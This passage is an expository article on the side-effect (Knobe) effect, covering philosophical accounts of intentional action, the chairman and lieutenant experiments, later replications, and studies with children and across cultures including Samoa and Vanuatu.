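# The side-effect effect: how good and bad outcomes change judgments of what was done intentionally

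## What does it ordinarily mean to do something intentionally?

The side-effect effect, also called the Knobe effect after the philosopher Joshua Knobe, is a pattern in how people judge someone who foresees a side effect of his action but does not care about it. People tend to say that he brought the side effect about intentionally if it is bad, but that he did not do so intentionally if it is good. Knobe (2003) reported the pattern from two short experiments in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*. In the better known experiment, a company chairman starts a profitable programme knowing that it will harm the environment in one version of the story and help it in the other. The result is puzzling because "intentionally" seems to describe the state of mind of the person who acts, and the chairman cares only about profit in both versions.

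How puzzling the side-effect effect is depends on what people ordinarily mean by "intentionally". Suppose a woman drills into her living-room wall early on a Sunday to put up a shelf. The shelf is her goal. The holes are her means. She wants them only because the shelf will not stay up without them. She also knows that the drill will wake the man next door, and she doesn't care either way. His waking is a side effect, an outcome of her action that is neither her goal nor a means to it.

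A means and a side effect can look alike, since she foresees both and wants neither for its own sake, but her plan depends only on the means. If the drill bit snaps, she looks for another because she still needs the holes. If the neighbour turns out to be away for the weekend, her plan has not failed, and she does not look for another way to wake him.

It seems wrong, then, to say that she intended to wake him. Whether she woke him intentionally is a separate, harder question. To intend an outcome is to have it as an aim or as part of a plan, and a person can intend something for weeks without doing anything. "Intentionally" describes how someone did something. Malle and Nelson (2003), in *Judging Mens Rea*, describe an experiment in which ordinary judgments of blame followed this distinction closely. They gave 72 undergraduates a story about Joan Edmonds, who dislikes a new colleague, knows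 that he hates getting phone calls at home, and decides to call him at six in the morning. In one version she does so. In the other she dials her mother's number, but a switchboard error connects her to the colleague, who is just as annoyed. On a scale from 0 to 7, the students' blame for the call averaged 5.7 in the first version and 1.5 in the second. Their blame for her having intended to call him was nearly the same in both (5.3 and 4.9).

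So a person can intend an outcome and cause it without causing it intentionally. Well before anyone ran a survey, philosophers were arguing about whether someone can also do something intentionally without intending it. Whether people can cause side effects intentionally depends on the answer.

### The Simple View and its critics

The most natural answer is that a person must intend to do something in order to do it intentionally. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, called this the Simple View. He gave the example of a driver who starts her car intentionally. She surely intends something, and since starting the car is what she does intentionally, it would be odd if she did not intend to do that. Bratman went on to reject the view, but he granted that it initially fits common sense and that much moral philosophy assumes it. On this view, the woman with the drill did not wake her neighbour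 intentionally, because she did not intend to wake him.

On an older rival account, which Bratman traces to Jeremy Bentham, a person can bring about an outcome intentionally without intending it, provided that she intends something else and expects the outcome to follow. The woman with the drill would then count as waking her neighbour intentionally, because she expected the noise to do so.

Gilbert Harman argued against the Simple View in a 1976 paper, *Practical Reasoning*. His first premise, as Bratman reports it, is that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, which would explain why "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go" sounds so strange. His second is that people sometimes do intentionally what they doubt they are managing to do. Bratman illustrates this with a case from Donald Davidson. A man at a typewriter tries hard to make ten carbon copies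 at once but doubts that it will work. He succeeds in the way he was trying to, and because of his skill, so it seems that he made ten copies intentionally. But he did not believe that he would, so if intending requires believing, he did not intend to make them, and the Simple View is false.

Harman's argument depends on its first premise, that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it, and Bratman doubted this. A cyclist can intend to stop at the bookshop on the way home while knowing that he is absent-minded and may well ride straight past. He plans to stop without believing that he will. A defender of the Simple View can therefore reverse Harman's argument and say that the typist obviously intends to make ten copies, so intending must not require belief.

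Bratman wanted a case without that weakness. An ambidextrous man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to guide a missile into a target in each. Both games are difficult, and he doubts that he will hit either target. He gets a reward for hitting one. He also knows that the games are linked to shut down if both missiles are about to strike, so he cannot hit both targets. He still tries for both because that gives him a better chance of hitting one. He hits target 1 through skill, in the way he was trying to.

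He seems to have hit target 1 intentionally. According to the Simple View, he must then have intended to hit it. Since his attitude to target 2 was the same, he must also have intended to hit that one, which gives him two intentions that he knows he cannot carry out together. Bratman holds that this would be irrational, because the point of intentions is to fit together into plans that a person can act on. But the man's strategy is not irrational, so he must have had neither intention, and he hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it.

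A defender of the Simple View could say that the man intentionally hit *one of the two targets*, which he did intend to do, rather than target 1 in particular. Bratman answers that the man's perception of target 1 in particular guided the hand he hit it with, and that he stopped because he saw that he had hit that target. This answer is persuasive, though it relies on a fairly fine intuition about what "intentionally" applies to. The case still involves an outcome that the player was trying to get.

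Bratman gave a plainer example of a side effect. A man runs a marathon knowing that it will wear down his sneakers. The sign that he does not intend to wear them down is that he thinks about how to reach the track by nine but not about how to wear down his sneakers. Bratman nevertheless thinks that the man may wear them down intentionally. He finds this clearest if the runner notices the wear as he runs and the shoes have some independent importance to him, perhaps as a family heirloom. Making the shoes an heirloom turns the wear into a loss without changing the runner's aims. Bratman did not settle the exact conditions, and he left open whether the agent must care about the outcome one way or the other.

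He concluded that someone who acts intentionally must intend something, but need not intend the very thing he does intentionally. He saw a benefit in this looser link, since our interest in holding people responsible can then affect which actions we call intentional without distorting what we say about their states of mind. Knobe and Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, later suggested that ordinary speech works roughly like this. On their account, people's use of "intention" follows their beliefs about the agent's psychology, while their use of "intentionally" depends partly on whether they think the behaviour morally good or bad. But the question was still open in 2001, when the philosopher Alfred Mele held that it is always wrong to call a side effect intentional. Knobe notes that Mele withdrew the claim in response to an early version of the paper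 on the chairman.

### Malle and Knobe's five components

Harman, Bratman and Mele all relied on what seemed natural to them to say about a case. Bertram Malle, a psychologist, and Knobe tried to find out what people without special training say, and published the results in 1997 as *The Folk Concept of Intentionality*. They used "folk concept" to mean the concept such people use when they call an action intentional, even if a philosopher or a lawyer would prefer a different one.

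The model they arrived at has five components in two stages. In the first stage, a person forms an intention. She has a desire for some outcome (a shelf on the wall) and a belief that a certain action will lead to it (drilling holes here), and together these lead her to intend that action. In the second stage, she acts. The action counts as intentional only if the intention causes it, she is aware of what she is doing while she does it, and she has the skill to do what she intends. Skill has no part in the first stage, because people can intend and try to do things they are no good at. Malle (1997) says in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* that every earlier model he and Knobe knew of, in psychology or philosophy, had left out at least one of the five components.

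Before looking for the components of the concept, they had to show that people shared one. In their first study, which Malle and Nelson describe, participants read short descriptions of 20 behaviours and rated each from 0 (not at all intentional) to 7 (completely intentional). About half first received a definition that said acting intentionally means having a reason for what one does and choosing to do it. The others relied on their own understanding of the word. The definition did not affect how much people agreed. The ratings of any two people correlated at 0.64 on average, and any one person's ratings correlated at 0.80 with those of the rest of the group. The reliability of the ratings as a whole was 0.99.

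That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it measures how stable the group's average rating is, and such figures rise as the group gets larger. The 0.64 is a better guide to how well two strangers would agree, and it leaves room for plenty of disagreement. A follow-up showed this disagreement by asking people for a yes or no on the same 20 behaviours. On 13 of them, either fewer than 10% or more than 80% said the behaviour was intentional. On the other seven, between 27% and 63% did. Malle and Nelson still see a kind of agreement here, in that people share the concept and recognise the same seven behaviours as ambiguous, which they can express on a scale but not in a forced choice. That is a fair reading of the ratings, but it is also a reason for some care with the experiments on side effects, since Knobe asked about the chairman in yes-or-no form.

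There is other evidence that people use the concept without being prompted. Malle had one group of students judge whether 20 behaviours were intentional and another group explain why someone might have done them. The first group's judgments closely predicted (a correlation of 0.93) whether the second group would offer a reason, such as what the person wanted or thought, or a mere cause. Explanations also affected judgments of intentionality. Given the ambiguous sentence "Anne drove above the speed limit", people took the speeding to be intentional if it was explained by a reason, and unintentional if it was explained by a cause.

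The 1997 rating study has held up. Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated it twice, with 46 participants and then with 817, and preregistered both attempts by recording their plans before collecting data. They again found high agreement between raters, and no evidence that the definition changed the ratings. However, Malle and Knobe had found ratings to be consistent whether participants imagined performing the behaviours themselves or watching someone else perform them. In the new data, people who took the actor's perspective gave higher ratings on average than people who took the observer's. People may therefore agree on how the behaviours rank, while their overall ratings shift with the perspective they take. Both replications covered only the rating study, so they don't directly support the five components, which depend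 on the rest of the 1997 work.

To identify the components of acting intentionally, Malle and Knobe first asked 159 undergraduates what they mean when they say that somebody performed an action intentionally. Twenty offered only a synonym such as "on purpose". Of the other 139, 54% mentioned exactly one component and 31% mentioned two or more. Two coders sorted the answers, and four categories covered 96% of the meaningful definitions.

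| Component | What a definition had to mention | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | intending, meaning, deciding, choosing or planning to act | 51% |
| Belief | thoughts, beforehand, about the act or its consequences | 39% |
| Desire | a wish for the outcome, or the outcome as a goal | 27% |
| Awareness | awareness of the act while performing it | 23% |

Nobody mentioned all four components. The researchers assembled the full list from many partial answers, and Malle and Nelson attribute the gaps to the wording of the question, which did not invite exhaustive answers. They also point out that people who named two components distinguished them with some care, saying for instance that a person thought about the action beforehand and was also fully aware of it while doing it.

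Skulmowski, Bunge and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios*, object that the categories are too broad. Deciding, planning and intending are different, and a coder who labels them all "intention" has let theory decide what the participants meant. The researchers instead asked people to make up examples of intentional and unintentional actions and explain why each was an example. Decisions and thoughts about the action emerged as separate considerations. The criticism of the coding is sound, but it matters less for side effects, since the woman with the drill has not decided or planned to wake anyone either. More surprisingly, the intentional actions people made up tended to have good outcomes, especially for the agent, while the unintentional ones mostly had bad outcomes for everybody. This appears to reverse the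 side-effect effect. The likely explanation is that people asked for an intentional action think of someone achieving a goal rather than causing a side effect.

Skill did not appear in the definitions. Malle and Knobe suspected that people had been thinking of social behaviour, where everyone has the necessary ability and so no one thinks to mention it. So they gave 141 undergraduates a story about darts. A novice hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on his first attempt. His partner calls it a fluke, and the novice tries again and misses badly. Most of the students (77%) agreed that he had wanted to hit it each time, but only 16% said he hit it intentionally the first time. In another version, he hits the triple 20 twice in a row, and 55% said the first hit was intentional.

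A more systematic test followed with 132 undergraduates. In the story, David tosses a coin to settle an argument with his friends about whether to go to a movie, and it lands on tails. The researchers varied three facts: whether David wanted to see the movie, whether he had heard that tails stood for going, and whether he had learned to make a coin land the way he wants or could do no better than chance. They asked whether David *tried* to make the coin land on tails, and whether he made it land on tails *intentionally*.

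When David had both the desire and the belief, 81% said that he tried, compared with 21% when he had only the desire and 31% when he had only the belief. Trying therefore takes both, as in the first stage of the model. The effect of skill on the answers about "intentionally" was unusually large for a survey. When David had the desire, the belief and the skill, 76% said that he made the coin land on tails intentionally, compared with 3% when he had the desire and the belief but no skill.

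This is the best evidence for the model, and it confirms that people distinguish intending to do something from doing it intentionally. But the coin story always implied that David was aware of what he was doing, so the only evidence for awareness is the free definitions, where fewer than a quarter of answers mentioned it. Skill is also a less fixed requirement than the coin story suggests. Cova's *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* describes later results for a story about Jake, who fires a rifle. When Jake hits a bull's-eye and wins a contest, 79% call the hit intentional if he is an expert, and 28% if his hand slips and the shot goes wild. When he shoots his aunt for her money, the figures are 95% and 76%. Jake was trying to kill her, so her death is not a side effect, but the result is an early sign that skill, one of the five components, matters less when the outcome is terrible.

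On this model, the woman with the drill does not wake her neighbour intentionally. She believes that the noise will wake him, she is aware of making it, and she is able to wake him, but she has no desire to. The model requires a desire for an intention, and an intention for doing something intentionally. Malle and Nelson reason in the same way about a dentist who knows that her patient will feel pain. Most people, they say, would be uncomfortable ascribing to her an intention to cause it. Malle and Knobe had thus kept the central demand of the Simple View, that a person intends whatever she does intentionally, and added awareness and skill. Knobe later summarised their 1997 conclusion as the claim that people consider an effect intentional only when the agent was specifically trying to bring it about, and called it too hasty. The stories about the darts and the coin could not have exposed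 the problem, because neither contains a side effect.

None of the five components concerns valence, meaning whether the person judging sees an outcome as good or bad. Suppose that on another Sunday the man next door has slept through his alarm, and the woman knows her drilling will wake him in time for his train. She still drills only for the shelf and doesn't care whether he wakes. On Bentham's account, she wakes him intentionally on both Sundays, because she foresees it both times. Under Malle and Knobe's model, she does so on neither, and people should answer "not intentionally" whether she has ruined his morning or saved it.

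## What did the chairman experiments find?

To test whether people answer "not intentionally" in both kinds of case, Knobe approached 78 people in a Manhattan park and randomly gave each one of two short stories. In the harm condition, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and wants to make as much profit as he can, so he tells the vice-president to start the programme. It harms the environment as predicted. In the help condition, the programme will raise profits and also benefit the environment. The chairman doesn't care at all about helping the environment but starts the programme for the same reason, and the environment benefits as predicted.

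Participants rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the chairman deserved, or how much praise if they had read the help story. They also said whether he brought about the side effect intentionally. Knobe (2006), in *The Concept of Intentional Action*, words the question as "Did the chairman of the board intentionally harm the environment?" In the harm condition, 82% said yes, compared with 23% in the help condition, where the question was about helping. These figures fit two groups of 39, with 32 people saying yes to the harm and 9 to the help. Samples this small give only rough percentages, but the 59-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points, so chance is a very poor explanation for it.

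People who say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally tend to explain it by his state of mind, pointing out that he knew what would happen and went ahead anyway. But the chairman in the other story knew just as much, and most people say he did not help the environment intentionally.

Of the two older accounts, the five-component model predicts a no to both stories and Bentham's account predicts a yes to both, so each matches the majority in only one story. The harm story casts doubt on two of the five components, desire and intention, because most people called the harm intentional without them. It does not challenge belief or awareness, because the chairman has both.

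Some participants may still have followed one of the older accounts consistently, but the experiment cannot identify them because nobody read both stories. If the two groups were alike, as random assignment should roughly ensure, at least 59% of people would call the harm intentional but not the help. Knobe concluded that it is a mistake to ask whether people regard side effects in general as intentional, because the answer depends on the side effect.

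### The lieutenant and his soldiers

To test whether the result came from something peculiar about how people think of corporations and pollution, Knobe moved the story to a battlefield and gave it to 42 people, again in a Manhattan park. A lieutenant orders a sergeant to send his squad to the top of Thompson Hill. In the harm condition, the sergeant objects that this will put the men in the enemy's line of fire and that some of them will surely die. In the help condition, he says that it will take them out of the line of fire and save them. In both conditions, the lieutenant replies that he knows this but doesn't care at all what happens to the soldiers, and that he cares only about taking the hill.

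Among people who read the harm story, 77% said that the lieutenant intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, while 30% of those who read the help story said that he intentionally took them out of it. The gap is 47 points, but only about 20 people read each story, so it could plausibly be as small as 20 or as large as 74. We therefore can't conclude that the effect is weaker here than in the chairman experiment, even though the measured gap is smaller.

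So the pattern does not depend on a company or on the environment. But the second experiment leaves other explanations open, because in both stories a man in command hears a forecast from a subordinate and says he doesn't care. Neither experiment tested how people would judge someone who regrets the side effect or keeps his feelings about it to himself.

Another worry is that people had to answer yes or no. Knobe's *Person as scientist, person as moralist* describes a later version in which people rated their agreement on a seven-point scale. On average, they moderately agreed that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and moderately disagreed that he helped it intentionally. These averages still fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, but they suggest a less sharp split than 82% and 23% do, and many people seem to find the question hard.

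### Blame and praise

When Knobe combined the ratings from the two experiments, the agents in the harm stories received an average of 4.8 for blame on the scale from 0 to 6, while those in the help stories received 1.4 for praise. People who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to say that the agent had acted intentionally (r = 0.53).

Part of that correlation comes from combining the conditions. Readers of the harm stories gave higher ratings and also said "intentionally" more often, so the two answers would correlate overall even if they were unrelated among people who read the same story. Based on the published figures, combining the conditions would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.34. The actual correlation is higher, which suggests a modest link among readers of the same story too.

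Knobe suggested that the difference in blame and praise may explain the difference in what people call intentional. If he is right, people sometimes reach a view about blame first, and it affects what they say about intention. One would expect the opposite order. In the story about Joan Edmonds and the early phone call, students seemed to work out first whether she had made the call intentionally, and to blame her accordingly. The correlation is compatible with either order. It is also possible that something else about the agent in the harm stories makes people both blame him and call the harm intentional.

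### Lucky shots

The stories of the chairman and the lieutenant don't test the skill component, because neither man has any difficulty doing what he does. Knobe (2003) reported four further experiments in *Intentional action in folk psychology*, which is also the source of the story of Jake and his rifle. That story involves no side effect. When Jake's hand slipped but he hit the bull's-eye anyway and won the contest, 23% said he hit it intentionally. When an equally lucky shot killed his aunt, 91% said he hit her intentionally. Cova describes later results that show a narrower gap in the same direction.

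The paper also tested a lucky shot with a good outcome. Klaus, a German soldier in the Second World War, believes that his regiment's mission will kill many innocent people. He decides to sabotage it by shooting the regiment's communications device, although he may face torture or death if anyone finds out. He is no better with a rifle than Jake, and his hand slips too, but the bullet hits the device and the mission fails. In this case, 92% of participants said he hit it intentionally.

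That result shows that badness is not the only thing that makes people say "intentionally". People judged Klaus's good outcome intentional but not the chairman's. One difference is that Klaus risks his life trying to save people, so he deserves a great deal of praise, while the chairman deserves hardly any. This fits Knobe's suggestion about praise and blame better than it fits the simpler idea that people call bad things intentional and good things unintentional.

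Malle was not convinced that morality explained the results about skill. In *The Moral Dimension of Intentionality Judgments*, he repeated Jake's stories with more than 200 college students and varied the verb in the question about the aunt.

| Question | Yes, after a lucky shot | Yes, after a skilled shot |
|---|---|---|
| Did Jake hit the bull's-eye intentionally? | 30% | 90% |
| Did Jake hit his aunt's heart intentionally? | 49% | 95% |
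| Did Jake shoot his aunt intentionally? | 84% | 90% |
| Did Jake kill his aunt intentionally? | 100% | 100% |

Luck made no difference when the question was about killing the aunt, but it made a large difference when the question was about hitting her heart. Malle's explanation is that hitting the heart is a more specific aim than killing. There is only one way to hit a bull's-eye, but a bullet can kill someone by hitting her in the head, the throat or the lungs. If Jake just wanted his aunt dead, a wild shot that killed her still achieved his aim. The same could be true of Klaus, since presumably a bullet anywhere in the device would have been enough.

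This accounts for much of the difference, though perhaps not all. A lucky hit on the aunt's heart still scored 19 points higher than a lucky hit on the bull's-eye. People had not simply overlooked the luck, either. When Malle showed students the lucky and skilled killings side by side, about 80% named skill as the main difference, but nearly everyone still called both intentional.

A better test would keep the aim equally specific in both stories. The philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer came close with an experiment, reported by Knobe, in which a man rolls a die hoping for a six and gets it. People said that he did not get the six intentionally when his goal was morally neutral, but that he did when it was immoral. Malle's objection does not apply, because the man hopes for a six in both versions. However, the immoral version needed a bizarre science-fiction plot to make rolling a six wrong, and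 this may have affected people's answers in other ways.

Other stories support Malle's broader point that people's judgments depend heavily on which description of the act they are asked about. Quillien's *Luck and intentional action* discusses one in which Joan wants to kill Bill and pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Only box eight contains poison. It opens, and Bill dies. People say that Joan killed Bill intentionally, but they tend to deny that she opened box eight intentionally, even though her chance of doing either was one in ten.

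Quillien thinks people are judging how strongly the agent's desire caused the outcome. Bill died because Joan wanted him dead, but it is much less natural to say that box eight opened because she wanted it to. On this view, skill matters because it makes the link between wanting something and getting it more reliable, and better odds can do the same. In experiments that Quillien cites, people used a machine that dispensed gumballs at random and got the colour they wanted. Others were more willing to say that these people got it intentionally if most of the gumballs were that colour, although using the machine takes no skill.

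If this is right, Malle and Knobe's fifth component was too narrow from the start, for reasons unrelated to morality, but a moral difference would still need explaining. For the aunt's case, Quillien suggests that people see a wrongful act as a stronger cause of what follows. He admits that lucky successes with good outcomes are harder to explain with current models of causal judgment, and Klaus's case seems to be one of these.

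### What differs between the two stories

This problem with descriptions does not affect the evidence about side effects, because "harm the environment" and "help the environment" are equally unspecific. Both chairmen hear a definite forecast, say they don't care about the side effect, and go ahead only for profit, and both forecasts come true. In *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, Knobe says that the only major difference between the stories appears to be the moral status of what the chairman does.

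The conditions also differ in smaller ways. In the harm story, the vice-president says that the programme will increase profits, "but" it will also harm the environment. In the help story, the word is "and". "But" presents the harm as an objection that the chairman ought to weigh, and the sergeant's warning about the line of fire opens with the same word. Participants in the harm condition also rated blame, while those in the help condition rated praise. Knobe mentions this rating before the question about intention. If participants answered in that order, those in the harm condition thought about how much the chairman was to blame before they judged whether he acted intentionally.

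A more serious difficulty is that readers may learn different things about the chairman's attitude from the two stories, even though he says nearly the same thing in both. In the harm story he has just heard a reason to stop, and he goes ahead anyway. A chairman who cared about the environment might have dropped the programme or asked for changes. In the help story he has no such reason, and even a devoted environmentalist would have started the programme. His decision therefore shows a willingness to do damage in the harm story, but almost nothing about how he feels in the help story. People who call only the harm intentional could be responding to that willingness.

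The lieutenant's story deals with a small part of this difficulty. The chairman says he doesn't care about "harming" in one story and "helping" in the other, whereas the lieutenant says in both versions that he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. The asymmetry still appears, so it does not depend on that change of verb. But saying he doesn't care what happens to men who are about to die is different from saying it about men who are about to be safe.

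Knobe later gave attitudes a larger role. He told Yale Scientific that the chairman is equally willing in both stories, but that people compare his willingness with different expectations. They expect a person to want to help the environment and not to want to harm it, so the same indifference looks shockingly willing when he harms it and shockingly unwilling when he helps it. On this explanation, morality still matters because it sets the standard against which people measure the chairman's attitude. Experiments testing this would have to vary the agent's attitude separately from the outcome, because in the 2003 stories about side effects the agent always says that he doesn't care.

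## Does the effect hold across samples, stories and cultures?

Knobe questioned 120 people who happened to be in a Manhattan park for his two experiments on side effects. The best evidence that other people answer the same way comes from a German national survey whose participants are drawn at random from private households. For *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) added a slightly reworded chairman case to the survey's 2023 wave. They analysed answers from 2,295 people, about half of whom read each story. Of those who read the harm story, 90.5% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read the help story, 7.5% said that he helped it intentionally.

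The gap of 83 points is wider than Knobe's 59, and comparing gaps understates the difference because percentages can't go below 0 or above 100. Odds have no upper limit. Among the Germans who read the harm story, 1,042 said yes and 110 said no, or 9.5 to 1 in favour of "intentionally". Among those who read the help story, 86 said yes and 1,057 said no, or 12.3 to 1 against. Multiplying these odds gives an odds ratio of about 116, compared with about 15 for Knobe's chairman experiment (4.6 to 1 in favour and 3.3 to 1 against).

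Knobe's experiment had only 78 people, so its odds ratio is imprecise, and the data are compatible with values from about 5 to 46. The range for the German survey is about 87 to 156. Since these ranges do not overlap, the effect seems to be stronger in the German survey, although this does not mean that eight times as many people show it. If the two groups in each study were alike, at least 83% of the Germans would call the harm intentional but not the help, compared with at least 59% of the New Yorkers.

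It is harder to say why the results differ, because the two studies also differ in language, country, wording and date, and people in a park are not a random sample of the population. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues compared their figures with those from earlier studies of the chairman case. No earlier study had found a higher percentage for the harm than theirs, and only one had found a lower percentage for the help. But about half of the earlier results were imprecise enough to be compatible with theirs.

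A large random sample also can't remove any effect of how the questions are ordered or worded. Like Knobe's study, the German survey asked about blame or praise before asking about intention, and it introduced the forecast of harm with "but" and the forecast of help with "and". If either feature makes people more likely to answer "intentionally" in the harm condition, it would have done so in Germany too.

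Knobe's correlation combined people who read different stories, so it left open whether blame and praise go together with judgments of intentional action among people who read the same story. The German data show that they do. Among the Germans who read the harm story, those who called the harm intentional gave an average of 5.3 for blame on a scale from 1 to 6, while those who did not gave 3.7. For praise in the help story, the averages were 3.9 and 2.3. Blame was also higher than praise among people who agreed that the chairman had acted intentionally, so those judgments cannot account for the whole difference between blame and praise.

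### Who shows a weaker or stronger effect?

Schmidt-Petri and colleagues also tested whether the gap between harm and help differed between groups of people, holding constant the other characteristics the survey recorded. The gap was 10.7 points wider among people in managerial positions than among others. It was 20.3 points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among people with no migration background, but second-generation immigrants did not differ reliably from that group. It was 7.1 points narrower among members of religious communities than among non-members, and 4.7 points wider among women than among men. Personality made no detectable difference.

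The researchers had no strong predictions for these exploratory analyses, and they tested more than a dozen characteristics without adjusting for the number of tests, so one or two of the differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence is weakest for the gender difference, which was significant only at the 10% level and dropped out when the researchers kept just the strongest predictors. The differences for immigrants and managers remained.

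Personal characteristics influenced people's answers far less than the story did. The statistical model fit the answers about as well without these characteristics as with them. Even in the group with the weakest predicted effect, religious first-generation immigrant men with young children, the model predicted that 71% would call the harm intentional and 43% would call the help intentional.

The researchers conclude from this variation that the effect almost certainly has no single true explanation. They may be right, but the variation alone doesn't establish this. People who all reason in the same way could still answer differently if some care more about the environment or understand the German word *absichtlich* a little differently. The researchers themselves suggest that language skills or moral norms might explain the result for immigrants.

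### Samples from 36 countries

The largest source of evidence from outside Germany is *Many Labs 2* (2018), which repeated 28 published findings with 125 groups of people in 36 countries and territories. The researchers preregistered every experiment and ran each one with about half of the groups. In the chairman experiment, 7,982 people rated how intentionally he had brought about the side effect, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.3 when the side effect was harmful and 2.2 when it was helpful. These averages fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, as they did in Knobe's own version with a seven-point scale.

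The difference between the averages is 1.75 standard deviations, up from 1.45 in Knobe's original experiment. A standard deviation measures how widely people in the same condition spread out around their average. Most of the 28 effects shrank, and only 15 were statistically significant in the original direction by the usual standard. The side-effect effect was the second largest. About 95% of the groups that received the chairman case showed a statistically significant side-effect effect, and none showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

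*Many Labs 2* also compared groups from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies with groups from other societies, and reports that this distinction accounted for very little of the variation in results. However, the comparison was exploratory and covered all 28 findings together. Also, many participants were undergraduates, and a student in a poorer country may have more in common with a student in a richer one than with a local farmer.

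In a separate project, twenty research teams in eight countries repeated 40 studies from experimental philosophy, the field that uses surveys and experiments to study philosophical questions. The studies were published between 2003 and 2015, and about 70% of the findings held up. That rate compares well with the one in *Many Labs 2*, but it covers the whole field and provides little evidence about the size of this particular effect. The failures included three findings about demographic groups, which is another reason to be careful with the German result about gender.

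### Young children

Leslie, Knobe and Cohen reported in 2006 that children as young as four show the effect, which suggests that it doesn't depend on adult ideas about companies and their responsibilities. In the typical story from early studies of children, a boy who loves frogs takes one to a girl's house, knowing that it will make her happy in one version and upset in the other. The versions differ in more than her reaction, because the boy doesn't care in either but brings the frog "just for himself" when it will please her and "anyway" when it will upset her.

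Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust*, point out that "anyway" suggests a boy who has thought about the girl's feelings and decided to ignore them, while "just for himself" suggests a boy who never considered them. The children may have been responding to that difference.

Researchers showed animated stories to 54 German children aged four and five. In one story, Anna wants to play with a mouse that shares a cage with a bunny. If she opens the cage, the bunny will come out too, which will make baby Timmy happy in one version and frighten him in the other. In both versions, Anna says she doesn't care what happens with Timmy and just wants to play with the mouse. The children were more likely to say Anna acted intentionally when Timmy was frightened. They showed a similar pattern when nobody was upset and the bunny merely broke an invented country's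 rule that bunnies should stay in their cages.

The effect therefore survived matched wording, but it was much weaker than in adults. Children said that the bad side effect was intentional only about half the time, compared with roughly 60% to 80% for children of similar ages in earlier research. Uneven wording may have raised those earlier figures, although the languages and stories differed too. The main analysis covered 46 children, and chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as theirs slightly more than 1% of the time, which is weaker evidence than the word "robust" suggests. The children's answers are better evidence that the effect starts early than of how strong it is at that age.

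### New stories

The German survey and *Many Labs 2* together put the chairman case to more than 10,000 people. Their answers give a precise measure of how people respond to the chairman, but they all concern a single story, and Knobe's story about the lieutenant added only a second.

In 2021, a group of British psychologists published two experiments, each with 24 new stories. In the first, 78 psychology students read all 24 stories, some with harmful side effects and some with helpful ones, and rated from 0 to 6 how intentionally the agent had brought about each side effect. They rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. The statistical model allowed for differences between stories as well as between people, so a few odd stories could not produce this result on their own.

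The agents in these stories said that they were not able to be concerned with the side effect, which sounds less callous than the chairman's statement that he didn't care. The side-effect effect still appeared, whether the story described the agent favourably or unfavourably. However, participants judged harm as more intentional when the agent was unpleasant, and help as more intentional when the agent was pleasant.

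In the second experiment, 52 students read about side effects that harmed or helped people or things most readers would regard well or badly, such as disabled children or imprisoned murderers. This time the forecast introduced both harm and help with "and also", and the students still rated harm as more intentional overall. The word "but" in the chairman's story therefore cannot fully explain the effect.

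The students also rated help as more intentional when it went to a disreputable recipient than to a deserving one. For harm, the order was reversed. Judgments of intention seem to depend on whether the person judging thinks the outcome is bad, even when it helps someone.

These experiments extend the effect to many more topics but few new kinds of situation. In every story, someone at work hears a forecast from a subordinate, disregards the side effect and goes ahead. As in the chairman study, the students rated blame or praise first. About four in five were women, and all studied psychology at British universities.

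### Samoa and Vanuatu

The side-effect effect also appears in people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in emotion, and, with at least some stories, in adults with autism. Such findings can make the effect look like a fixed part of human psychology, an idea that Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017) tested in *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*.

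The story was changed to make sense in a farming village. A leader hears that a new agricultural policy will increase the community's profits and either damage or improve the environment. He says that he cares only about profit, and the policy goes ahead. In most places the leader was a company's chief executive, but in Samoa, Vanuatu and a Bribri village in Costa Rica he was the village's High Chief. Participants rated blame or praise, then answered yes or no to whether he had acted intentionally.

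| Group | Number of people | More often called intentional |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 30 harm, 30 help | Harm |
| Students in Atlanta | 12 harm, 13 help | Harm |
| Seoul | 18 harm, 16 help | Harm |
| Mexican coffee workers | 16, who read both | Harm |
| Guatemalan migrant workers in Mexico | 17, who read both | Harm, marginal |
| Company employees in Honduras | 18 harm, 17 help | Harm, marginal |
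| Bribri villagers in Costa Rica | 9 harm, 12 help | Harm, marginal |
| Villagers in Vanuatu | 67, who read both | Help, marginal |
| Villagers in Samoa | 73, who read both | Help |

The results in the table come from the first story each person read, so the groups who read both stories had only about half their members in each condition. The Mexican coffee workers, for example, had roughly eight people per story. A marginal result in Costa Rica or Honduras may therefore be the usual effect in a sample too small to detect it. Small samples cannot explain the reversals in Samoa and Vanuatu, which supplied the two largest groups.

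The published percentages imply that 37 of the people who read both stories in Samoa gave different answers to the two, of whom 27 called only the help intentional and 10 called only the harm intentional. In Vanuatu, 28 people gave different answers, of whom 18 called only the help intentional and 10 called only the harm intentional. The reversed pattern was therefore more common than the usual one in both places, but about half of the people in Samoa and more than half in Vanuatu gave the same answer to both stories.

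Robbins and colleagues describe both splits as statistically significant at the 1% level. This is correct for Samoa but appears to be a mistake for Vanuatu, where a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would happen by chance nearly one time in five. On the first stories people read, the reversal in Vanuatu was also not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.096), so the case against universality depends mainly on Samoa.

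Rural life and poverty do not explain the reversal. In two small groups who worked on the same isolated plantation, all 16 Mexican coffee workers and 13 of the 17 Guatemalan migrants called only the harm intentional.

### Chiefs, commoners and co-workers

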